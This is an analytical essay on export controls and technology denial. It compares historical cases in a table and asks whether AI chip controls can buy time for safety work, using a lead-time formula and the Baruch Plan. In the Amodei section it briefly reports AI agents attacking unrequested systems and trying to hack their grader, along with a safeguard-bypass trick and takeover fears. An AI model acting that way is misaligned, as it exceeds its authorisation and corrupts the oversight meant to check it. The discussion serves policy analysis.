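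The other view is that the shock will pass as Chinese chips replace foreign ones. Tan Kong Yam, a Singaporean economist, thinks the lesson for China is that it can't depend on the goodwill of American executives. Beijing has reportedly withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it seems willing to accept a shortage for now.

The first reading has more support for 2027. Nvidia supplied 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, Chinese factories are running near capacity, and Chinese firms may not make competitive stacked memory until 2028. The second reading may be right after 2027 if Chinese production grows quickly.

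Neither reading has had a real test yet. Data centres abroad that already served Chinese customers can keep serving them until mid-February 2027, so Chinese developers will have trained the models they release this winter largely on the computing supply they had before the rule. The rule's effect should become visible only in models they begin training after that deadline.

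## How much lead time has denial bought, case by case?

Estimates of the time gained by denial range from a few months for Chinese AI models to 17 years for India's cryogenic rocket engine. Two cases have no usable estimate.

| Technology | When denied | When obtained | Observed gap | Attributable delay | Confidence | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet microelectronics | 1949–50 onward | Copies of each American microprocessor after 3–7 years | 8–9 years for the whole industry in 1986 | 1–3 years | Low | Nothing; copying and smuggling shortened it |
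| Iran's centrifuges | By the US from the 1950s, by suppliers jointly from 1975 | First full cascade, April 2006 | About 50 years from the first simple machines, 19 from Iran's first blueprints | No figure; 2–4 years for whole bomb programmes elsewhere | Very low | Khan's network and work at home |
| India's cryogenic engine | 1992–93 | January 2014 | 51 years behind the US, 27 behind the Soviet Union | 11–17 years | Medium | Home-built engine |
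| India's supercomputer | Mid-to-late 1980s | July 1991 | At least 3 years | About 3 years, for a weaker machine | Medium | Many modest processors working in parallel |
| China's Tianhe-2 upgrade | 2015 | June 2018 | About 3 years | 0–3 years | Medium | Chinese-made chips |
| Chinese jet engines | 1989 | WS-10 about 2010; WS-15 in flight tests by 2023 | At least 18 years for the J-20's engine | No figure | None | Three decades of work at home; Russian engines filled the need meanwhile |
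| EUV lithography machines | 2019 | Not yet | At least 7 years, still growing | About 7 years, still growing | High | Nothing yet |
| AI chips, judged by Chinese models | October 2022 | Access never fully stopped | 4–8 months in 2026 | A few months at most through 2025; no figure since | Low | Not over; smuggling, renting and Chinese chips shorten it |

The confidence ratings mostly reflect how clear it is what the target would have had without the controls. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine and India had signed a contract for its engine, so both delays can be counted from a known date. No similar order or contract shows which engines China would have bought after 1989, or how soon its factories could have made them. The EUV figure covers only the machine. SMIC has made 5-nanometre-class chips without it, so the delay to the chips is shorter.

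The lead time bought by denial is hardest to estimate for centrifuges. The National Security Archive reports that American occupation authorities in West Germany stopped a German firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, so denial began before the West had a simple, reliable machine. Controls can't explain all 19 years between Iran's first blueprints and its first full cascade of 164 machines. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 to January 2006 while it negotiated.

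The choice of dates can greatly change the estimated lead time. Goswami starts India's supercomputer case with the American sanctions that followed its 1998 nuclear tests and treats the National Supercomputing Mission of 2015 as India's response, which gives a lead time of 17 years instead of three. But India had built the PARAM 8000 seven years before those sanctions. The mission also had a different goal, a national network of machines. It has so far installed 37, with a combined speed of about 40 petaflops, less than half that of China's TaihuLight alone.

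### What separates long delays from short ones

Comparative studies tend to name similar factors. CISSM's *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), a historical review from the University of Maryland, lists the security and economic climate, the characteristics of the technology and how far it has developed. Goswami gives most weight to how much of the supply chain the denying states control and how well they cooperate, and rates nuclear, space and (at least initially) chip controls high on both. Those two factors cannot be the whole explanation, because competent countries have developed a basic centrifuge in one or two years, while India needed two decades for its engine.

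The number of units a target needs is a poor guide on its own to how well denial will work. A handful of EUV machines would help SMIC a great deal, and it has none after seven years, while Chinese AI developers need chips by the hundred thousand and have obtained them. World supply and the seller's ability to track its products also matter. Epoch AI estimates that the compute smuggled into China is about 3 percent of the world total, which is easy to lose among legitimate orders. ASML sells far fewer machines and services them itself, so its machines are easier to track.

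Having few suppliers matters more, but only at the hardest step. Few companies made machines like the Cray that India wanted, yet India could buy ordinary processors from Britain and combine them. Few companies enrich uranium, but many workshops can make centrifuge parts. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and nobody has managed to assemble one from common goods. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, similarly argues that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have set China back years, whereas chips are made in the billions and are hard to restrict. The EUV and AI chip rows support his argument up to 2025. The shortages that Chinese companies reported in late 2026 suggest that he was too dismissive of chip controls, which had left renting chips legal until then.

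Both engines require a lot of unwritten know-how, and both took about 20 years or more. Centrifuge programmes also suggest that know-how matters. Iraq and Iran both started in 1987, according to Wood and colleagues. Iraq hired disaffected German engineers and was testing a modified European design by January 1991. Iran had blueprints and parts, but the first tests with uranium gas that it later admitted took place in 1999. Part of the difference must come from money and politics, but export controls applied to both countries. However, the need for know-how lengthens the time a country takes to master a technology more reliably than it lengthens the delay caused by denial. India lost time to denial because Glavkosmos had agreed to teach it how to make the engine. China had a licence and technical help for the Spey engine and still needed more than 25 years.

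A target's absorptive capacity affects the delay from denial in two opposing ways. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how Soviet managers made British exporters of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns. A country that weak at using technology loses little when a seller refuses, because it would have used the purchase poorly. A very capable country loses more at first but replaces the item sooner. The longest delays attributable to denial should therefore occur in countries in between, which could have used the technology well but could not soon have made it. India in 1992, which had an experienced rocket agency but no cryogenic engine, fits this pattern, as does China with EUV machines, though two cases are too few to test it well.

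Wealth doesn't give a country the capacity to complete a bomb project. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, calculated that countries whose projects succeeded had an average income of $3,773 per person at the start, in 1990 dollars, against $5,520 for those whose projects failed. He thinks the successful countries let their scientists make the technical decisions.

Agreement among partners seems to be necessary for a long delay but does not guarantee one. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, compared 20 cases of American economic pressure on 11 criteria and concluded that adversaries who can supply the target matter as much as allies. Russia was such a supplier for both engines, but it sold the finished product and passed on little of the knowledge. It withheld most of it from India in return for American money. With China, it had an obvious commercial reason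 not to train a competitor, regardless of the Western embargo.

Kilcrease also argues that a country's overall economic leverage matters more than any single chokepoint. That may be right for forcing a government to change its policy, but the EUV row suggests that a single chokepoint matters more for delaying a technology, since one Dutch company's product accounts for the clearest delay in the table.

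### Five years in a fast field and a slow one

The same five-year lag can be trivial or enormous, depending on how quickly the leader is moving:

| Field | Pace | What a five-year lag amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges for a first bomb | A design from around 1960 is still good enough | Almost nothing |
| Chip manufacturing | A new process about every 2 years | 2.5 generations |
| AI models, by the length of task they can complete | Doubles about every 4 months | 15 doublings, or roughly 33,000 times |

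The chip figure uses the dates of TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes, 2018 and 2020. The AI figure uses scaling01's estimate and assumes that the trend would hold for five years, which is uncertain. Even short delays matter at that pace. If controls caused three months of the present gap, Chinese models can handle tasks only about 40 percent shorter than they could have without controls.

India's engine is the opposite case. Its design dated from the 1980s, but in 2014 it could still put a two-tonne satellite into its planned orbit. After a long delay, India had what it had originally wanted.

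Lewis recalls that in the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in high-performance chips, or four years if a generation takes two. SMIC trails TSMC by about five years, judging by when each first made comparable chips. The officials would presumably have called that a success, but China's own weaknesses explain part of the lag, and Lewis believes the policy mainly encouraged China to build its own industry.

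Fast progress can also make a control obsolete if the military need stays fixed, as happened with the American computer thresholds of the 1990s. Kemp told MIT News that the machine tools needed to build the bomb were state of the art in the 1950s, and that modern industry has moved well beyond them. Denying a rival a fixed capability therefore tends to work only for a time, but denying it the newest version of a technology can keep it behind for as long as the leader keeps improving that technology and the controls hold.

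Goswami expects chip controls on China to have a substantial effect for three to five years. By 2030, he expects China to make chips that are inferior to the best but adequate for most civilian and military uses. That would end the delay around then if China needs only adequate chips, but would leave it behind if it needs to match the leading AI developers.

### Biases in the record

Refused licences rarely make news the way leaks do. The sale of Toshiba and Kongsberg equipment to the Soviet navy is famous, while a licence refused in the same year left only a record in a file. The figures attached to famous leaks are also widely repeated. A summary of Goswami's research from the Takshashila Institution (2026) compares a gain of $17 million with a loss of $30 billion, the figures usually given for the Toshiba sale and the damage it did. Merton points out that the $30 billion rested mainly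 on a claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

A roundtable of reviews published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, discusses a book by Miller on nuclear sanctions. Leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue a bomb, so those with most to lose may never start a programme. Researchers who study only existing programmes see mainly the governments that had already decided to endure sanctions, and conclude that pressure seldom works. The same could be true of technology denial, but nobody has counted the purchases that governments never attempted.

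Undetected leaks, by contrast, make a control look tighter than it is. The West learned the scale of Soviet technology collection only because a KGB officer handed over the files, and estimates of AI chip smuggling still rest largely on guesses about how much investigators have missed.

Many of the surviving estimates, including Mountain's, come from officials with budgets to defend. The Defense Department argued for more money both on the grounds that controls worked and on the grounds that leaks had been disastrous. The CIA, which did not run the controls, was "consistently bearish" about them, according to its former economist James Noren, quoted by Merton. Noren said this was because the United States often failed to win its allies' cooperation and Moscow usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

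Later writers also disagree. The Jamestown Foundation paper says that controls "played a critical role" in the Cold War, whereas Levin and colleagues report that even studies designed to find an effect on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. Those studies don't rule out an effect of one to three years, which would be hard to detect when experts could only place the technology gap somewhere between five and ten years.

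Abandoned programmes have no completion date, so average completion times exclude them. Hymans's average of 17 years for later bomb projects covers only the minority that succeeded, and the table omits Argentina's Condor II for the same reason.

Guessing when an abandoned programme would have finished is risky. International inspectors concluded in 1997 that Iraq, left alone, might have had a bomb made with its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans objects that this assumes Saddam Hussein never invaded Kuwait and was still committed to the project, both of which are doubtful. Official schedules are no more reliable as a baseline. China tested its first bomb three years ahead of its original target even though the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, so a comparison with the plan would imply that the withdrawal sped China up.

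Larger samples do not necessarily settle such questions. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known count of sanctions cases, found that 34 percent succeeded. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), supporters and critics of sanctions both cite that study but dispute whether the figure is valid or impressive. Technology denial has no comparable count. An earlier National Academies panel concluded that a strictly quantitative weighing of the costs and benefits of export controls was infeasible.

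The cases in the table are also not a random sample. The Soviet Union, India and China were large countries with strong scientific institutions, and they left the best records partly because they eventually built much of what others refused them. Iran is the only smaller state in the table. Countries that gave up early, or never had the engineers to try, may have lost far more time to denial than any of these, or none if they could not have used the technology.

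## Can compute controls buy time for safety work?

Some people who want to slow AI development support chip controls for safety reasons. They argue that the controls keep Chinese developers behind, that American developers can therefore slow down without being overtaken, and that everyone can use the extra time to make AI safer. Some evidence supports the first claim, since controls may have set Chinese models back by a few months. The other two depend mostly on choices that American companies and governments have yet to make.

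Washington did not design the controls to buy time for safety work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general became a concern about China. Policymakers then paired slowing China with helping American companies race ahead. Buying time for safety would require slowing China without helping American companies race ahead.

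### Amodei's case

The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei worried that a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

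The essay also answers the old objection that nobody knew what to do with extra time. Amodei agrees that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

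Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises Amodei as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei's essay therefore also asks Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Rhodium Group also concludes from this argument that anyone who thinks AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits has a reason to want the strictest possible controls.

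In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and recommends working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

In May 2026, Anthropic forecast a 12-to-24-month American lead and presented it as "breathing room" in which democracies could set the rules for AI. It recommended spreading American AI faster at home and abroad, not slowing down. But it also argued that a close race is bad for safety, because companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate.

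It also gave evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This supports the view that it matters who leads, although the evidence covers only how the two countries' developers behaved while the Americans were ahead.

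Anthropic would gain commercially if Washington followed this advice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to the company's ambitions. Nvidia, the leading opponent of tighter controls, sells the chips they restrict. Jensen Huang's argument that controls push China towards self-reliance is also an argument for letting Nvidia sell more. Neither company is neutral, so the case has to be judged on its logic and numbers.

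### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is G months ahead, meaning that a rival working at the leader's old pace would need G months to reach the leader's present position. The leader slows to a pace r, and the rival moves at a pace f, both measured as fractions of the leader's old pace, with f greater than r. The rival then closes f − r months of the gap every month, so it draws level after

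*G / (f − r)* months.

By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in r × G / (f − r) months at its old pace. The difference between the two periods is the time gained:

*time gained = G(1 − r) / (f − r)*

Take a lead of nine months, the most that Ahmed thinks Chinese models may fall behind, and a leader that halves its pace (r = 0.5):

| Rival's pace (f) | Rival draws level after | Time gained |
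|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 0.6 | 90 months | 45 months |

If the rival advances at the leader's old pace (f = 1), the time gained equals the lead, however sharply the leader slows. With a nine-month lead, a leader that stops completely gains nine months over the next nine months, while one that slows by a tenth takes seven and a half years to gain the same amount. This is Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead.

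At that rate, the lead of mid-2026, which most estimates then put at four to six months, would not give Amodei the year or two he wants. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic forecast would be exactly enough, but that forecast would have to come true first. If the rival moved at 0.8 of its old pace and the leader at half, a lead of a little over seven months would be enough to gain a year.

When the rival is slower, the leader also gains more time by slowing down than by stopping completely, because the rival takes longer to catch up. With f at 0.8 and a nine-month lead, a complete stop gains 11 months, half pace gains 15, and a pace of 0.7 gains 27. But the 27 months would take seven and a half years to accumulate, and nobody can expect both countries to keep a steady pace for that long.

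The formula assumes the leader uses up its whole lead. A leader that insisted on staying three months ahead could use only six months of its nine-month lead, and would gain six months if f were 1.

It also treats the whole lead as available, without separating out the part that controls created. Suppose, for illustration, that without controls the lead would have been six months and the rival would have kept up its old pace. The leader could then have gained six months by slowing down. If controls lengthened the lead to nine months and did nothing else, they added three months. If they also cut the rival's pace to 80% of what it was, a leader at half pace could gain 15 months, nine of them due to the controls. Controls therefore add much more time if they slow the rival from now on, as a cut in the supply of compute might, than if they only held it back in the past.

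Faster progress could shorten or lengthen the estimated lead. In November 2026, the outside evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If Chinese developers sped up as much, they would cover nine months of progress at the old pace in four and a half months, and the leader would have half as long for safety work. If they lacked the compute to speed up, the lead would grow.

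### If the rival is copying

China's AI progress may depend on America's. *America First*, an essay written soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, points out that American companies warn that China could overtake them but also say that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If the second claim is right, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, and the United States might not need a treaty.

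The formula shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of the rival's pace that comes from copying, and suppose that share slows in step with the leader while the rest continues as before. Then f = (1 − s) + s × r, and the time gained simplifies to

*G / (1 − s)*

If 40% of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader (s = 0.4) and the leader slows to half pace, the rival slows to 80% of its normal pace (f = 0.8), and a nine-month lead adds 15 months for safety work. If the share is 50%, the lead adds 18 months. If the rival copies nothing, it adds only nine.

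Nobody has measured s. The essay presents the idea as speculation and proposes that researchers estimate how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones. Distillation helped Kimi K3 but doesn't explain most of its ability, so s is probably well above zero and well below one.

Copying would not slow immediately, either, because a developer nine months behind still has nine months of released American models to learn from. It could close much of the gap at its usual pace and slow only as it neared the frontier, so the simplified formula overstates the slowdown in the early months. The leader could make copying slow sooner by keeping its best models private, but it would lose sales.

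Washington could also try to stop the copying outright, as Anthropic recommends. In the example with s at 0.4, that would cut the rival's pace to 0.6 and raise the time gained from 15 months to 45. Such a large jump from a modest change in f is a reason to treat the formula with caution, since a small error in either pace changes the answer by years when the two are close. The rival would also probably respond by moving some of the engineers who had been copying to work of their own.

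### Would American companies slow down?

Export controls do not slow other American companies. Early in 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States could build models at or near the frontier, compared with one in China. If one American company slows down on its own, its nearest competitor is therefore another American company. If that competitor is two months behind and does not slow down, the first company gains two months for safety work, even if every Chinese developer is two years behind.

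Many people inside the companies want to solve this together. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei, several other senior Anthropic figures and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed an open letter asking for the means to pace frontier AI development, and that Anthropic endorsed it. At least one well-known OpenAI researcher also signed. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay.

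Signing takes little effort, however, and Anthropic's own pace doubled in the year it began calling for restraint. This doesn't make the call insincere, because the argument is that no one can risk slowing down alone, but it does show that a lead over China will not automatically turn into safety work. Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for others. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, and it has a 14-day speed limit on AI building the next AI, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. Two weeks is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, but the limit is meant to keep humans involved in each step, not to use up the lead.

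A binding limit would need a law. Amodei notes that competitors face legal obstacles to agreeing on a slower pace and would need government support. The US government did not offer that support in September, when President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The administration has since signed an accord with AI companies that favours steps like embedded evaluators. Democrats will also control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so a speed limit may have better prospects than in September.

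Fear of China is the usual reason for rejecting AI safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments that do so give up lasting rules for leads that disappear within months, since AI capabilities spread quickly. Its main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor measure of time, and the gap in months has been more stable. But even a stable gap of half a year is short, so Abiri's point still applies to any policy that sacrifices safety to gain a few months. It also weakens the argument for buying time, because a lead that vanishes quickly leaves little time for safety work.

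Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the companies have more room to slow down than these numbers suggest. Parrack measures the American lead by computing power, about nine times China's, rather than by months. As AI does more of the research, more compute means more artificial researchers and more experiments running in parallel. A leader that had slowed down could therefore speed up again faster than its rival, and would keep its advantage even if the rival caught up on test scores.

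The American compute advantage over China is a better reason for slowing than the lead itself, but it depends more heavily on the controls. Enforcement could double the compute gap in 2027, according to Rhodium, and loose rules could shrink it. Parrack considers two cases, one in which export controls fail and one in which China pools its compute and the United States cannot. If five American companies shared a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a pooled Chinese project, and some of each company's compute would be used to serve customers.

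### Is a year or two enough?

Safety researchers may need the newest models to make progress. Amodei implies this in his comparison with bacteria, where he says that years of extra time before 2023 would have been nearly useless. Future models may have faults that present ones lack, so a year spent studying present models might solve some problems and miss others. This favours slowing development over stopping it. At half pace, a leader with a nine-month lead builds nine months' worth of better models over the 18 months before the rival catches up, and researchers have twice as long to study each one. It also favours saving the lead for the most dangerous period, when the models worth studying exist, though nobody knows in advance when that will be.

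Companies also hope to use AI to speed up safety research, which gives them another reason to want better models first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, calls these plans "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make a superintelligent AI safe.

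The disagreement with Amodei affects whether the United States needs an agreement with China. If safety work needs only one or two years, the United States could in principle gain that time alone, with a lead at the top of Anthropic's range or a rival that slows too. If the work needs many years, no forecast lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China would suffice. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If talks fail, the fallback is to slow China down.

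Nobody has aligned a superintelligent system, so there is no good way to settle how long safety research needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Any precise estimate of the time needed could be criticized for the same lack of argument. But an extra year of study is useful whether the whole task takes two years or ten, provided that gaining it does not make an agreement harder to reach.

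### Does denial help or hurt an agreement?

Anthropic claims that talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. A government that is far behind has more to gain from a deal that stops its rival moving further ahead, and denial gives the United States something to offer in return. Chinese officials could also decide that accepting inspection is the only way to get the chips they want.

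Beijing's response to the September essay suggests the opposite. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The state newspaper Global Times quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who said Amodei admits that pacing AI will eventually need Chinese cooperation, yet calls for restrictions to slow China down. Chinese officials obviously benefit from this argument, and they would probably object to the controls whatever reason Americans gave. But the plan does ask China to cooperate with the country that is trying to hold it back.

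Bauschard also raises the more dangerous possibility that an American lead could provoke China. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, a longer lead could buy less safe time than a shorter one.

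Evidence from 2026 suggests that denial and limited cooperation can coexist. During a state visit in September, nearly four years after the first broad chip controls, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei's November essay praises. Two months later, Washington issued its rule on remote access, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But a limit on training, unlike a hotline, would require major sacrifices from both sides, and no government has yet tested whether China would accept such a limit.

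### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States has once before held a clear lead in a dangerous technology while it tried to negotiate limits. It was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. That four-year lead was twice the longest that Anthropic forecasts in AI.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

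Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order of the American plan. All countries would first ban the bomb, and those that had any would destroy them within three months. Inspection would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its only advantage over a much larger army in return for a promise, while the American plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the talks failed.

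The lead probably did not cause this failure on its own. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and might have refused any plan that stopped it. Some historians partly blame Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto, which American officials such as Dean Acheson thought unnecessary. The United States also did not seem to be using its lead to slow down. It passed a law restricting nuclear cooperation even with Britain, and in July 1946, while the commission was meeting, it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

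American officials also thought they had more time than they did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years, and only days before the first Soviet test the CIA's best guess was still mid-1953. A leader that overestimates its lead will bargain too hard and too slowly. In the formula, it overestimates G or underestimates f, and it discovers the mistake only when the rival catches up.

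The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, when the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were closer in size. Each country could check the other's compliance with both agreements from outside, using instruments or satellites, but could not have checked the mines and factories covered by the Baruch Plan that way. The ability to verify an agreement seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the lead.

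### Counting chips

Advanced chips may be easier to monitor than uranium was. The Soviet Union found ore in its own territory that American analysts did not know about, whereas almost all advanced AI processors come from a handful of factories, which depend on a few suppliers of machines and memory. This concentration makes denial possible, and it could also let inspectors count the chips and see where they go.

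*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for a "pause button". Factories would enter each chip in a global registry, sellers would check who was buying, and inspectors would track chips from owner to owner. Built-in limits could also stop a chip from joining a cluster above a certain size, or disable it after a set amount of use unless the regulator renewed its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these hardware limits are not ready to deploy, and that governments have not shown the will to use them.

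An agreement would also need a threshold. Two common proposals are 10²⁰ calculations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ calculations in total for a training run. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the first threshold. At full speed, that cluster would reach the second in about 28 hours. But 2,000 H100s could reach it in two months, so inspectors who only looked for huge clusters would miss many forbidden runs. They would also need to check how long chips had been running.

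Any fixed compute ceiling would also become a worse guide to a model's ability as methods improved. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 would have stayed under the 10²⁵ ceiling and OpenAI's o1 would have exceeded it, although the two performed almost equally well. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given ability with less compute. The American supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s had the opposite problem, because ordinary computers kept becoming powerful enough to exceed them.

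Denial both helps and hinders this kind of monitoring. As long as Chinese factories make only a small part of the world's AI compute, most of the chips that matter pass through companies in the United States and its allies, which can be asked to keep records. But tighter curbs strengthen Beijing's incentive to make its own chips, as experts told AFP, and foreign suppliers have no record of those. If China succeeded in replacing foreign chips, inspectors would depend on access to SMIC and its customers, which would be about as hard to negotiate as the access to Soviet mines that Baruch sought.

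Smuggling has already made the count less reliable. The difference between Epoch AI's lowest and highest figures for smuggled compute is enough to fill 13 clusters at the proposed threshold. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are easier to find than smuggled ones, because they sit in commercial data centres in countries that Washington can press for information. The November rule may therefore slow Chinese developers while moving more of their work onto chips that nobody outside China can inspect.

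An alternative is to sell chips on condition that the buyer accepts monitoring. Under the nuclear treaty system, states similarly get access to civilian technology if they open their facilities to inspectors. This has kept most members from building weapons, but some have still run secret programmes. A monitored chip in a known data centre would be harder to misuse than a reactor, provided an owner with skill and time could not remove its built-in limits. Such sales would also raise the rival's pace, f, and so reduce the lead they were meant to protect.
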